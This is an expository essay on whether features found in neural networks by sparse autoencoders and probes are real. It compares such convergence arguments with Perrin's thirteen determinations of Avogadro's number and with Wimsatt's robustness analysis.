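# Convergence arguments for the reality of neural network features

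## Features in neural networks and the question of whether they are real

A convergence argument concludes that something is real because several procedures that work in different ways give the same answer, and the best explanation seems to be that they have all detected it. The French physicist Jean Perrin argued this way for molecules early in the twentieth century, and the philosopher William Wimsatt later turned the pattern into a general test of reality, which he called robustness. A similar argument now appears in research on artificial neural networks, where it is applied to *features*. On the usual account, a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", that a network represents somewhere in its internal calculations. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by their inner workings, relies heavily on features, but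 its practitioners disagree about whether features exist in the network or only in people's descriptions of it.

### From a trained network to a feature

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. It computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic that use a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to them that improve the predictions. The random starting point is called the *seed*. Two training runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce networks with different weights that do roughly the same job. Nobody designs the procedure that the finished weights carry out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the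 study of such networks a "strange science" because researchers can read every number in a network and still not know how it performs its task.

While the network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. Treated as a vector, the list marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model from the AI company Anthropic, a transformer with a single layer. The part they wanted to understand has 512 units, or neurons, so every token yields an activation vector of 512 numbers.

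Most neurons in a neural network don't stand for a single thing. For example, a neuron in one language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a *direction*, meaning a particular combination of neurons, instead of its own neuron. The directions can overlap somewhat without much confusion because any one passage of text has only a few of the properties.

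Researchers who already have a property in mind usually look for such a direction with a *probe*, a simple classifier. They collect activation vectors for tokens labelled "Arabic script" or "not Arabic script" and fit one coefficient per neuron, so that the weighted sum is high for the Arabic tokens and low for the rest. If the probe sorts new tokens correctly, the activations contain that information, and the coefficients give a direction.

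A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is the amount of that direction present, which is never negative. Training pushes the rebuilt vector to be close to the original and the sum of the amounts to be small, which leaves most of the amounts at zero for any given token. Each entry in the dictionary is called a *latent*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 most closely. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, and people still have to look at the texts on which it is active and work out what, if anything, those texts share.

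One of the 4,096 latents is active on Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent misses some Arabic tokens, including the prefix "al-" (roughly "the"), on which a different latent is active instead. No single neuron matches the latent, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mix of non-English languages.

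Bricken and colleagues also intervened on the latent. When they subtracted its contribution from the activations (*ablation*), the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model's continuation shifted into Arabic script. The SAE's training did not use these effects on the output, so they were an independent check on the latent.

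*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call "features": single neurons, directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary, and components of circuits (the subnetworks behind particular behaviours). The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), prefers the word to "concept" because it is neutral, since some latents may correspond to whole propositions or even goals. A more serious ambiguity is that "feature" can refer to either the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, or its *content*, what it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow this distinction from the philosophy of mind in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. In the example, the vehicle is a direction among 512 neurons, and the content is Arabic script.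 Here, "feature" will mean the property, and "direction" or "latent" the internal item. The distinction matters because someone can doubt that a network has any such vehicle without doubting that Arabic script exists.

### Realism and instrumentalism

Bricken and colleagues ask whether a network whose activations break down into latents is really built out of features, or whether features are only "a convenient post-hoc description". They remain agnostic, but add that their comparison of two networks suggests features "have some existence beyond individual models", which is a convergence argument.

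Realists about features hold that features are parts or properties of the network, or of the world it models, and exist however anyone describes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call features "unseen entities that we must posit and discover", as subatomic particles were. They want explanations of networks to be *ontic*, which means that the entities in them are real. In their example, an explanation says that the aether pushes a bottle and the bottle pushes a pen off a desk. Each step causes the next, but the explanation is wrong because there is no aether. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an older metaphor for the same aim, "carving neural networks at their joints".

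Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present an unusually exact form of realism in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate that, for every input, the vector inside the model is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of one feature ("mentions cats", say), and that at most K of the M features are active at once. They then prove that no other decomposition is as efficient, provided the inputs are varied enough to explore every combination of K features. Any other well-behaved dictionary of directions that reproduces the vectors exactly must allow for at least K features per input, or at least 2K if it has fewer than M entries. If it has M entries and allows for only K features per input, it is the original dictionary with the entries in a different order.

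An example gives the intuition behind the theorem. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from the window every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, that person would need "sidewalktree" plus another word for the missing sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" make a better vocabulary. Peng and colleagues call the features in the unique decomposition *atomic*. They say the theorem does not show that atomic features exist, since it depends on the postulate, and they acknowledge that SAEs differing only in seed learn different latents.

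Instrumentalists treat features as tools for prediction and control, without claiming that they exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as "a type of scientific realism", in search of the one true explanatory algorithm, and argues for a pragmatic alternative. On this view, an explanation is a *surrogate model*, a simpler stand-in for the network that researchers fit to answer certain questions, such as what the output would be if they set a given activation to zero. To judge a surrogate, researchers have to specify which questions matter, what forms of explanation they will admit, and how they will score errors. They do not also have to show that the surrogate's parts correspond to the network's own parts.

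Something like this attitude also exists as a working policy. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the head of a Google DeepMind team explains the team's turn from full reverse engineering to problems where it can test its progress on proxy tasks. A realist could make the same choice simply because reverse engineering is slow. Williams and colleagues are harder to classify. They reject the assumption of a "One True Decomposition" and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. But their model is biology, where ecosystems, organs and cells are all legitimate levels of description, and few biologists conclude from this that organs aren't real.

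Instrumentalists and realists can agree on every measurement of the Arabic latent, including the effects of ablating it. They would disagree if another dictionary instead divided the same text among three narrower latents and predicted the model's behaviour equally well. For an instrumentalist, there would be no further question about which dictionary is right. A realist like Peng thinks there is still a fact about which dictionary contains the network's own units, and that one or both may be wrong.

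### Two kinds of convergence

Results can agree in two quite different ways, and discussions of features often run them together.

*Convergence of methods* occurs when different methods find the same feature in the same network. In a 512-neuron model, for example, a researcher might fit a probe to labelled Arabic text, train an SAE without labels, and search by intervention for the direction that most affects the prediction of Arabic characters, then check whether the directions align. Retraining the SAE with a new seed would only repeat the same method.

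A test for *convergence of networks* applies the same instrument to different networks. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer with the same data and settings but a different random seed, and trained an SAE on that one too. The twelfth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the twelfth neuron of the other, so they compared the latents' activity instead of their directions. Over about 41 million tokens, the latent in the second network that best matched the Arabic latent in the first had a correlation of 0.91 with it, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. This latent also responds to Arabic script, and ablating it has similar effects.

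Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE latents, provides a looser example. It lists a latent in Llama-3.1-8B, a far larger model trained by a different company, that the language model GPT-4o mini labelled "various forms of the Arabic script". This is a match between descriptions, not a measured correlation.

For example, putting three kinds of thermometer in one pan of water helps establish how hot the water is, while moving one thermometer between three pans helps establish whether the pans are the same temperature.

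### Three conclusions

Someone who says that convergence shows features to be real may have any of three claims in mind:

- **(A)** The feature is a real part of this network's computation.
- **(B)** The feature is of a kind that recurs across networks.
- **(C)** The feature tracks structure in the world.

Conclusion A is about one set of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's work to give three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry *information* about the property, as a successful probe would show. The network must *use* that information, so that removing it hurts performance. *Misrepresentation* must also be possible, meaning that an intervention should be able to make the network treat an input as having a property it lacks. For the Arabic latent, the statistics on where it is active are relevant to information,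 ablation is relevant to use, and the list of numbers that turned into Arabic script is relevant to misrepresentation. A realist will also require that this latent, and not some regrouping of it with others, be the unit in which the network computes.

Conclusion B, called *universality*, has a weak and a strong form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines weak universality as convergence in the algorithms or recurring computational patterns that networks implement, even where the internal representations differ, and strong universality as convergence of the representations themselves towards a shared form. A high correlation between two latents shows that they are active on the same tokens, but not how similar the computations around them are.

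Conclusion C is a claim about the world outside the networks. The best-known version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even if their training objectives and kinds of data differ. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use predictive success, rather than agreement, to defend a version of C. They argue that if a network's representations did not at least roughly correspond to things in the world, its accurate predictions on new data would be a miracle.

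A, B and C do not always hold together. A property might be readable from the activations of every network but used by none, in which case it recurs but A fails. B can also hold without C, as the Arabic example illustrates. The model's input format often splits an Arabic character into two tokens. The latent described above is active on the second token, and another latent in the same dictionary is active on the first. Any network with that input format might well come to represent "first half of a split character", but nothing in Arabic writing corresponds to it. Whether people can understand a feature is a separate question. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two networks could converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description. A, B and C are therefore tested separately below.

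### The argument in four steps

Philosophers of science use the word *determination* for any one procedure that detects a thing or yields a value for it. With that word, the convergence argument runs as follows:

1. There are several determinations of the supposed entity.
2. Their results agree.
3. This agreement would be improbable unless the determinations had a common source.
4. That common source is the entity itself.

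In the argument from convergence of methods, the determinations in step 1 are the probe, the SAE and the intervention, which agree if they pick out the same direction in the same network. In the argument from convergence of networks, the determinations are SAEs trained on separate networks, and the agreement is the 0.91 correlation or a similar result.

The meaning of "the entity" in step 4 depends on the conclusion. In A, it is a direction that this particular network uses in its computation. In B, it is a kind with instances in many networks, much as "heart" names a kind with instances in many animals. In C, it is Arabic script, which existed before anyone trained a network on it.

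## Perrin's thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number

Philosophers' standard example of the four-step argument is Jean Perrin's case for molecules, which he developed in Paris between 1908 and 1913. His determinations all measured Avogadro's number, and he took their agreement as close to proof that molecules exist. Philosophers of science still disagree about why the argument was so good and whether it was really an argument for the existence of molecules.

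### What was in dispute

By 1900 chemists had worked successfully with atoms for nearly a century, but only with ratios between them. Twelve grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen or with 32, and with no amount in between. This makes sense if a molecule of the resulting gas contains one carbon atom and either one or two oxygen atoms. But as Perrin (1926) pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, the laws and formulae of chemistry would stay the same if every atom became a thousand times smaller, or even infinitely small. A chemist could therefore use the formula H₂O and still believe that water was continuous.

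Physicists had gone further with the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a crowd of molecules in constant motion and its pressure as the effect of their impacts on the walls. But the theory disagreed seriously with experiment, as van Fraassen (2008) recounts in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*. If the molecules are smooth, hard spheres, warming a gas should take about 1.67 times as much heat at constant pressure as at constant volume, but experiments gave 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, wrote in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". Van Fraassen thinks the critics of atoms wanted a way to measure the quantities in the theory. He doubts that they objected merely because nobody could see atoms, since a rival programme called energetics, which took energy as basic, also postulated invisible quantities. Perrin himself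 still regarded the choice between continuous and discontinuous matter as a question of "taste" in 1901, according to Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*.

In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain the same number of molecules. A gram-molecule of a substance (now called a mole) is the amount that, as a gas, fills the same volume as 32 grams of oxygen. For water this is 18 grams. If Avogadro was right, every gram-molecule contains the same number of molecules, called Avogadro's number, or N, and dividing 18 grams by N gives the weight of one water molecule. The modern value of N is 60.2 × 10²². If matter were continuous, N would have no finite value. Physicists had already estimated N from the viscosity of gases, using rough assumptions about the shape and packing of molecules, and their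 results ranged from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²².

### One determination, step by step

Microscopic grains in a liquid never come to rest. They jitter about irregularly, which is known as Brownian movement. In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out how far a grain should wander if the molecules of the liquid were bombarding it. The knocks on a small grain never quite cancel out, so it lurches one way and then another. The fewer and heavier the molecules, the rougher the bombardment and the further the grain travels, which means that one can measure the travel and calculate the number of molecules:

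N = RTt / (3πaζX²)

Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, t the time between two observations, a the radius of the grain and ζ the viscosity of the liquid. X² is the mean squared displacement along one horizontal direction.

Einstein derived the formula by expressing the grains' diffusion coefficient, D, in two ways. Grains that wander irregularly spread through a liquid as sugar does, with D = X²/2t. In a vertical column at equilibrium, this spreading balances the grains' tendency to sink. Einstein assumed that the grains exert the same osmotic pressure (the pressure on a membrane that lets only the liquid through) as an equal number of molecules would, and that the friction on them follows Stokes' law for a sphere in a liquid. Under these assumptions, the balance gives D = RT/(6πaζN). Setting the two expressions for D equal gives the formula for N.

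The formula uses only the straight-line distance between a grain's first and last positions, not its true speed. Nobody could measure that speed, because the grain's path looks equally jagged however often one marks its position.

Perrin (1916) describes the measurement in *Atoms*, the English translation of his 1913 book. He repeatedly centrifuged tiny spheres of plant resin until he had a batch of nearly equal size, with a radius of 0.367 micrometres. He then watched one grain at a time through a microscope and marked its position every 30 seconds. He always followed the first grain to appear in the centre of the field, since choosing the most visible ones would have favoured large grains and raised N slightly. In 500 observations, the root-mean-square horizontal displacement was 7.84 micrometres. Its square is 61.5 square micrometres, and half of that belongs to each of the two horizontal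 directions, so X² is about 30.7 square micrometres. For water at 20 °C, the formula then gives N ≈ 69 × 10²². Perrin's own figure for his most accurate series was 68.8 × 10²².

The formula holds only if the movement is completely irregular, so he tested that too. He redrew all 500 displacements from a common starting point, and their endpoints scattered around it in about the proportions that the laws of chance predict. In other series he varied the mass of the grains by a factor of 15,000 and the viscosity of the liquid by a factor of 125, and N stayed near 70 × 10²².

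Perrin's earlier method measured how resin grains in water thin out with height, rather than their displacements. The grains thin out as air does up a mountain, but over hundredths of a millimetre instead of kilometres, and the rate depends on the weight of a grain and on N. The experiment gave a value for N of about 68 × 10²². Perrin noted that almost any result had been possible beforehand. N would have come out close to zero if the grains had shown no measurable thinning, and enormous if they had all sunk to the bottom.

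A third calculation uses radioactive decay instead of liquids. Physicists counted alpha particles from flashes on a screen and jerks of an electrometer needle, and found that one gram of radium emits about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ per second. Each particle marks the decay of one atom. A gram-atom of radium (the amount that contains N atoms) weighs 226.5 grams, and a fraction of 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ of any sample decays each second. So N = 226.5 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ / (1.09 × 10⁻¹¹), or about 71 × 10²².

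### The table in *Atoms*

Perrin closed the book with a table of thirteen values.

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Brownian movement: distribution of grains by height | 68.3 |
| Brownian movement: displacements | 68.8 |
| Brownian movement: rotations | 65 |
| Brownian movement: diffusion | 69 |
| Critical opalescence (the cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point) | 75 |
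| Blue of the sky | 60 (?) |
| Spectrum of a black body | 64 |
| Charged spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity: charge of the alpha particles | 62.5 |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 |
| Radioactivity: energy radiated | 60 |

The question mark is Perrin's. He concluded that the agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty".

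The thirteen values average about 66 × 10²², roughly 10% above the modern figure, and eleven of them are too high. If each had been equally likely to fall above or below the true value, a split this uneven would have occurred only about one time in fifty. Perrin's confidence in a method was no guide to its accuracy. He thought the theory behind the gas-viscosity value could be wrong by perhaps 30%, but the value was within 3% of the modern one. He thought the height-distribution method was accurate to about the precision of his measurements, but its value was off by 13%. So the table is much better evidence that molecules exist than that a gram-molecule contains 66 × 10²² of them. The first conclusion requires only that the values be finite and roughly equal, and a 10% error in the same direction does not affect that.

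There are also fewer than thirteen separate lines of evidence. The editorial commentary in Einstein's collected papers attributes both critical opalescence and the blue of the sky to fluctuations in density, so those two values share a theory. All four radioactivity values are proportional to counts of alpha particles, so a counting method that ran 10% high would have raised all four by 10%.

### Twelve equations without molecules

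Directly after the table, Perrin gave his opponents a way out. It should always be possible, he wrote, to describe what we can see without appealing to things we can't. Each row of the table has an equation that sets N equal to some combination of measured quantities. Put any two of those combinations equal to each other, and N disappears. With displacements and radium, for instance, the result is

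RTt / (3πaζX²) = A/λ

where A is the number of alpha particles that a gram-atom of radium emits per second and λ is the fraction of the radium that disappears per second. To find the left side one needs a microscope, a thermometer and a clock, and to find the right side a sample of radium. Neither side mentions the number of molecules in anything. Thirteen equations for N yield twelve independent equations of this kind. Perrin's own example was that someone who measures the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron can predict how fast grains one micrometre across will diffuse in water.

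An instrumentalist can accept all twelve equations and use them to predict one laboratory's results from another's. They can treat N as a convenient shorthand for the equations and decline to take the last step of the convergence argument, which infers from the agreement that the entity exists. Similarly, someone could describe the match between two networks' Arabic latents as a correlation between two lists of numbers, plus some similar ablation effects, without asserting that either network contains a feature.

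Perrin replied that nobody would have found the equations without the molecular theory, and that discarding it now would be like cutting the roots of a living plant. An instrumentalist can accept this history, since false theories have also led people to true equations. A stronger realist argument is that the twelve equations are odd on their own. Furnaces, resin grains and radium have no obvious connection, so each equation is a separate brute fact unless there are molecules, in which case all twelve follow from there being one number. Realists and instrumentalists disagree about whether such brute facts need an explanation, and another measurement would not settle that. The instrumentalist's position also depends on theory more than it appears to. Van Fraassen notes that the equations count as purely observable only relative to the theory that produced them. For instance, calculating A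 from the flashes on the screen requires taking each flash as one decay.

### Five readings of the argument

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, Cartwright (1983) defended belief in theoretical entities but not in the fundamental laws of physics. Several incompatible laws may organise the same data equally well, so a law's success doesn't show that it is true. But an effect can't have a cause that doesn't exist. On this reading, which is close to Wesley Salmon's view that the results have a common cause, Perrin inferred the *most probable cause* of what he observed. He couldn't fully trust the model behind any one calculation, but if every result had been an artefact of its own experiment, their agreement on N would have been an extraordinary coincidence.

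Mayo (1986), in *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence*, objects that this argument rules out only chance. Suppose that photographs of someone always show a halo around the head, whichever camera or laboratory produces them. The halo is then no accident of the film, but its cause could be a mirror or a stained-glass window rather than anything about the person. To identify the cause, one also has to show that the result would be practically impossible without it. Mayo thinks Perrin did that by testing the irregularity of the Brownian movement, not by pointing to the thirteen values. If some outside disturbance had moved the grains, neighbouring grains would have drifted together, and they didn't. The objection seems right, and it applies to networks too. The match between the two networks' Arabic latents can't be luck, but its cause could be either Arabic script or something in how people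 built and trained both networks.

According to Chen and Hricko, Peter Achinstein reads Perrin as first *eliminating other causes*, by arguing from experiments that only molecules could plausibly produce Brownian movement. Perrin then argued, on this reading, that his results were very probable if molecules existed. The physicist Léon Gouy had done much of the eliminating, and Perrin (1910) summarised his work in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*. Gouy found the same movement at night in the country as by day near a busy street, so passing traffic wasn't shaking the liquid. The movement persisted after the liquid had been given plenty of time to reach an even temperature, which counted against convection currents. He also cut the light to a thousandth of its strength and changed its colour, with no effect.

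Elimination can rule out only the causes that someone has thought of, and in 1908 one of these remained. According to Coko's *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, many French physicists suspected that electric forces from ions in the liquid also moved the grains. Gouy's checks could not rule this out, but comparing values of N could. An additional push would have made the displacements larger, so N calculated from them would have been smaller than N calculated from the height distribution. The two values were almost equal. Achinstein's reading therefore depends on the numerical agreement more than the word "elimination" suggests. Gouy's work pointed to some agitation inside the liquid, and the agreement on N then connected that agitation with the molecules of gas theory.

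Stathis Psillos puts the argument in terms of *probability*. Chen and Hricko set out his version, in which AH is the atomic hypothesis, n is Avogadro's number and N is the value 6 × 10²³. The quantity f is the probability of finding that value if AH is false, divided by its probability if AH is true. (Psillos calls f the Bayes factor, a term that more often refers to the same fraction upside down.) The premises are:

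1. f is very small.
2. n = N is the case.
3. The probability of AH before the evidence is not very low.

It follows that AH is highly probable given the evidence. The rule behind this is

P(AH given the evidence) = P(AH) / [P(AH) + f × P(not-AH)]

If f is 1/1000 and AH starts with a probability of 10%, the evidence raises that probability to about 99%. If AH starts at 0.01%, the same evidence raises it only to about 9%, which is why Psillos needs the third premise. He thinks Perrin justified that premise by ruling out other explanations of Brownian movement.

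Chen and Hricko object that it's unclear what AH is. If it is only the claim that matter is discontinuous, they doubt that it explains enough to deserve a reasonably high starting probability. If it includes the details of the kinetic theory, such as perfectly elastic molecules, Perrin's results didn't confirm it. The objection is fair, but AH could be an intermediate hypothesis, such as "matter consists of separate molecules in constant motion, with the same average energy as a suspended grain". This is specific enough to yield Einstein's formula without specifying the shape of a molecule.

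The first premise has a deeper problem. "Not-AH" covers many hypotheses, including one on which there are no molecules but all twelve equations still hold. On that hypothesis the agreement is just as probable as on AH, so f is small only if this "as if" hypothesis had very little probability to begin with. Before 1908 hardly anyone would have given it much, since nobody who rejected molecules had a reason to link furnaces with resin grains. But that judgement comes from outside the experiments. And an instrumentalist like van Fraassen declines to choose between AH and the "as if" hypothesis, and a calculation that starts by dividing the probability between them can't force him to.

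Chen and Hricko themselves propose a criterion of *countability*. Being discrete means being countable, so if experimenters can determine how many of some unobservable thing a given quantity of material contains, they have good reason to believe the thing exists. By determining the number of molecules in a gram-molecule, Perrin showed that molecules exist in a minimal sense, as discrete particles too small to see. He did not show that they are elastic, or that all atoms of an element are identical (the discovery of isotopes later showed that they aren't). Chen and Hricko acknowledge that countability isn't necessary for being real, since water isn't countable, or sufficient, since the characters in a novel are. They reply that nobody counts fictional characters by experiment, and that nobody ever determined the number of particles per unit of phlogiston or caloric, two substances chemists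 once believed in.

Their modest conclusion is attractive because it explains how Perrin could be right about molecules while using a partly false theory of them. But counting molecules can't replace agreement between methods. Gas theorists had calculated the number of molecules per gram-molecule decades before Perrin, and this didn't settle whether molecules exist, because a calculation that assumes molecules will always return some number of them. The figure began to look like a count when other methods, with other assumptions, returned it too. Features do badly on this criterion. Researchers choose the number of latents in an SAE's dictionary, so it can't be a count of what is in the network.

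Van Fraassen denies that Perrin was trying to settle whether molecules exist. He thinks Perrin's achievement was to finish the *empirical grounding* of the kinetic theory. On his account, scientists require such grounding for a theory's quantities. Under some conditions, measurements together with the theory must determine each quantity's value, and different measurements must give the same value. Newton's physics illustrates the first requirement. When two weights hang over a pulley, their acceleration gives the ratio of their masses, but only for someone who already accepts Newton's laws. Atomic theory had earlier failed the second requirement, which van Fraassen calls concordance. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and couldn't reconcile the results with Avogadro's hypothesis. He later said that he would like to erase the word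 "atom" from science. Van Fraassen thinks Dumas was frustrated by a quantity whose measured values disagreed, where other philosophers have seen a principled objection to invisible things.

Van Fraassen's reading fits much of what Perrin did. Perrin worked within the kinetic theory from the start, and his measurements would have had no meaning outside it. The reading fits less well with what Perrin said he was doing. Coko documents that in 1908 Perrin's stated aim was to prove that molecular agitation was the only cause of Brownian movement. Perrin then used the agreement among the values of Avogadro's number to defend both the values and the doubtful assumptions behind them. Van Fraassen concedes that Perrin's prose encourages the realist reading, but thinks scientists seldom distinguish, as philosophers do, between a true theory and a promising one. He may be right about that. The larger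 difficulty is that the values might not have agreed. Van Fraassen accepts that the results were "up to nature", but he does not ask why they agreed. A realist thinks they agreed because molecules exist. Nothing in the episode forces van Fraassen to ask the question, so his reading is still possible, but it leaves out the step from agreement to molecules that changed the minds of Perrin's contemporaries.

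### What gave the case its force

Coko lists nine traits that made the argument unusually strong, and four of them apply most directly to other convergence arguments. The first is that all thirteen methods gave values for *one number*. Each method produced its value before anyone compared it with another, and a value could be wrong by 10% or by a factor of ten. Comparisons between features rarely have this form. For example, the correlation between the two Arabic latents measures how well they agree, rather than a property of Arabic script measured separately in each network.

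The calculations also relied on different physical laws. For example, the displacement formula depends on Stokes' law, but the calculation from the loss of radium would be unaffected if that law were badly wrong for microscopic grains. This protected some calculations from shared errors more than others, since the radioactivity values have much in common. Robert Hudson reads the case differently, as the use of one trusted method to calibrate the others.

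Perrin had little *freedom to adjust the values*. N is the same constant in every equation, so he couldn't choose a convenient N for each phenomenon. Nor could he easily have tuned an input that two methods shared to suit both. N varies with the inverse cube of the grains' radius in the height calculation, but only with its inverse in the displacement calculation. If Perrin had taken the radius to be 5% too small, the first value would have risen by about 17% and the second by about 5%, so the two would have diverged. Coko adds that several groups determined N at about the same time without knowing one another's results, and that Perrin considered this lucky. Perrin still had some choice over which experiments to trust. He repeated one height series because the grains weren't uniform enough, and the value dropped from 70.5 to 68.2. That change is small for a number that might have come out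 almost anywhere. A researcher matching latents has more freedom, because they search thousands of candidates in the second network and keep the best.

Finally, there was *a real chance of disagreement*, and for a while the results did disagree. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed Brownian movement in Paris and found that the displacements did not fit Einstein's formula. Perrin, who already had his value from the height distribution, suspected that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. He measured the displacements himself, with grains whose radius he knew accurately, and got 70.5 × 10²², the same value his height experiments had given at that time. Coko regards the conflict as conclusively resolved, which is a little generous, because in *Atoms* Perrin called Henri's method "quite correct" and admitted that he did not know what had gone wrong with it.

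## Wimsatt's robustness analysis as a test of what is real

Scientists in many fields argue from agreement, but usually only in footnotes and passing remarks. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, tried to set out the method behind these arguments. He took the word "robust" from the biologist Richard Levins and much of the idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Other writers call the same strategy triangulation, independence of route or, as Nederbragt (2003) prefers, multiple derivability.

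Wimsatt holds that robustness separates the real from the illusory. When we look at a table, feel its edges and knock on it, the boundaries we find roughly coincide, and he thinks this is the main reason we take the table to be real. A mirage fails the test because there is nothing to touch where the water appears to be. He suggests that seventeenth-century philosophers relied on the same idea when they held that shape and size belong to objects, but colour and taste only to the perceiver, since we can both see and feel a shape but only see a colour.

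### The four procedures

Robustness analysis, in Wimsatt's account, consists of four procedures:

1. Examine several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for whatever stays the same across them, or across their results.
3. Find out how far this invariance extends and which conditions it depends on.
4. Explain any relevant cases where it fails.

Perrin's work on Avogadro's number includes all four: the thirteen methods, their agreement, the tests with different grains and liquids, and the attempt to explain Henri's conflicting result.

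The last two procedures are easy to neglect, because once a result has survived several changes, researchers have little reason to look for one that would break it. Campbell gives an example of what they can miss. Space scientists enhanced pictures of Mars by adding many images together, which averaged out random noise and made the planet's fixed features stand out. This also erased Mars's moon Deimos, which was never in the same place twice. Because the scientists already knew that Deimos existed, they were able to fix the program to find it.

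In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) wants the kind of criterion that working scientists use to tell a genuine result from an artifact. He does not promise certainty, only a criterion that "you're better off using than not".

### Why several routes are safer than one

Wimsatt's main argument, which comes from the statistical theory of reliability, is that several routes to a conclusion can be reliable together even if none is especially reliable alone. Suppose that each of m routes has the same probability p of failing, and that they fail independently. The probability that all of them fail is then pᵐ. If p is 0.2, a single route fails 20% of the time, two routes both fail 4% of the time, three all fail 0.8% of the time, and five all fail 0.032% of the time, or about once in 3,000 cases.

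A long chain of reasoning, by contrast, fails if any step is wrong. If each of twenty steps has a 5% chance of error, the whole chain is sound with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With three independent chains of this kind, the chance that at least one is sound rises to about 74%. Wimsatt therefore thinks that fallible people should prefer many short routes to one long one, even if a theory with few axioms and long proofs looks more elegant.

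In this formula, pᵐ is the probability that every route fails, which is different from the probability that something is unreal when every route has detected it. If five methods each give the wrong answer 60% of the time, whether or not the thing exists, they will all be wrong together only about 8% of the time. But five positive results from such methods are evidence against the thing, since they are 7.6 times more probable if it doesn't exist. With methods that are wrong 20% of the time, five positive results are 1,024 times more probable if it does exist. Eronen (2015), in *Robustness and Reality*, credits Brett Calcott with the general point that adding more methods does not help if they are right less than half the time.

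The number of candidates tested also matters. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained has 131,072 latents. If none of them corresponded to anything real, and five independent methods each wrongly accepted one latent in five, about 42 latents would still pass all five tests. When the methods measure a number, however, pᵐ overstates the chance that they all agree on a wrong value. Perrin's methods could all have failed and still disagreed, because there are many wrong values.

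All this assumes the failures are independent. Wimsatt warns that two methods can work in physically different ways and still tend to fail together. If five methods share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all of them would fail if it were false, then adding more methods that share it can't bring the chance of a joint failure below 10%.

### Agreement among models and agreement among instruments

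Population biologists can't describe an ecosystem in full detail, so their models contain simplifications that they know to be false. Levins's remedy, which he summed up in 1966 as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," was to treat one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all led to a similar result, he called it "robust", since it probably didn't depend on any one simplification.

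*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) illustrates the method with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Members of two groups start on random squares of a checkerboard. Even if everyone is content when a third of their neighbours belong to their own group, the board ends up divided into homogeneous neighbourhoods. A modeller can then change the size of the board, or how far each person can see, and check whether segregation still occurs.

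Eronen argues that Wimsatt was mainly interested in the robustness of entities and properties, whereas Levins applied the idea to theorems, which are statements about what follows from certain assumptions. For Wimsatt, an entity or property is robust if people can access it in several independent ways, for instance by detecting it, measuring it and producing it.

The difference matters because of an objection that Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised in 1993. They argued that Levins's method would be a strange, non-empirical kind of confirmation, since a modeller can show that a result is robust without observing anything. For example, a modeller can learn that Schelling's checkerboards segregate without studying a city. Houkes and colleagues develop the point using a version of the model that varies how far people can see. Segregation might occur at every range of vision, but we learn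 about a real city from this only if one of the models is accurate enough about that city. The models must also share some assumptions to be models of the same thing, and the result may come from those shared assumptions.

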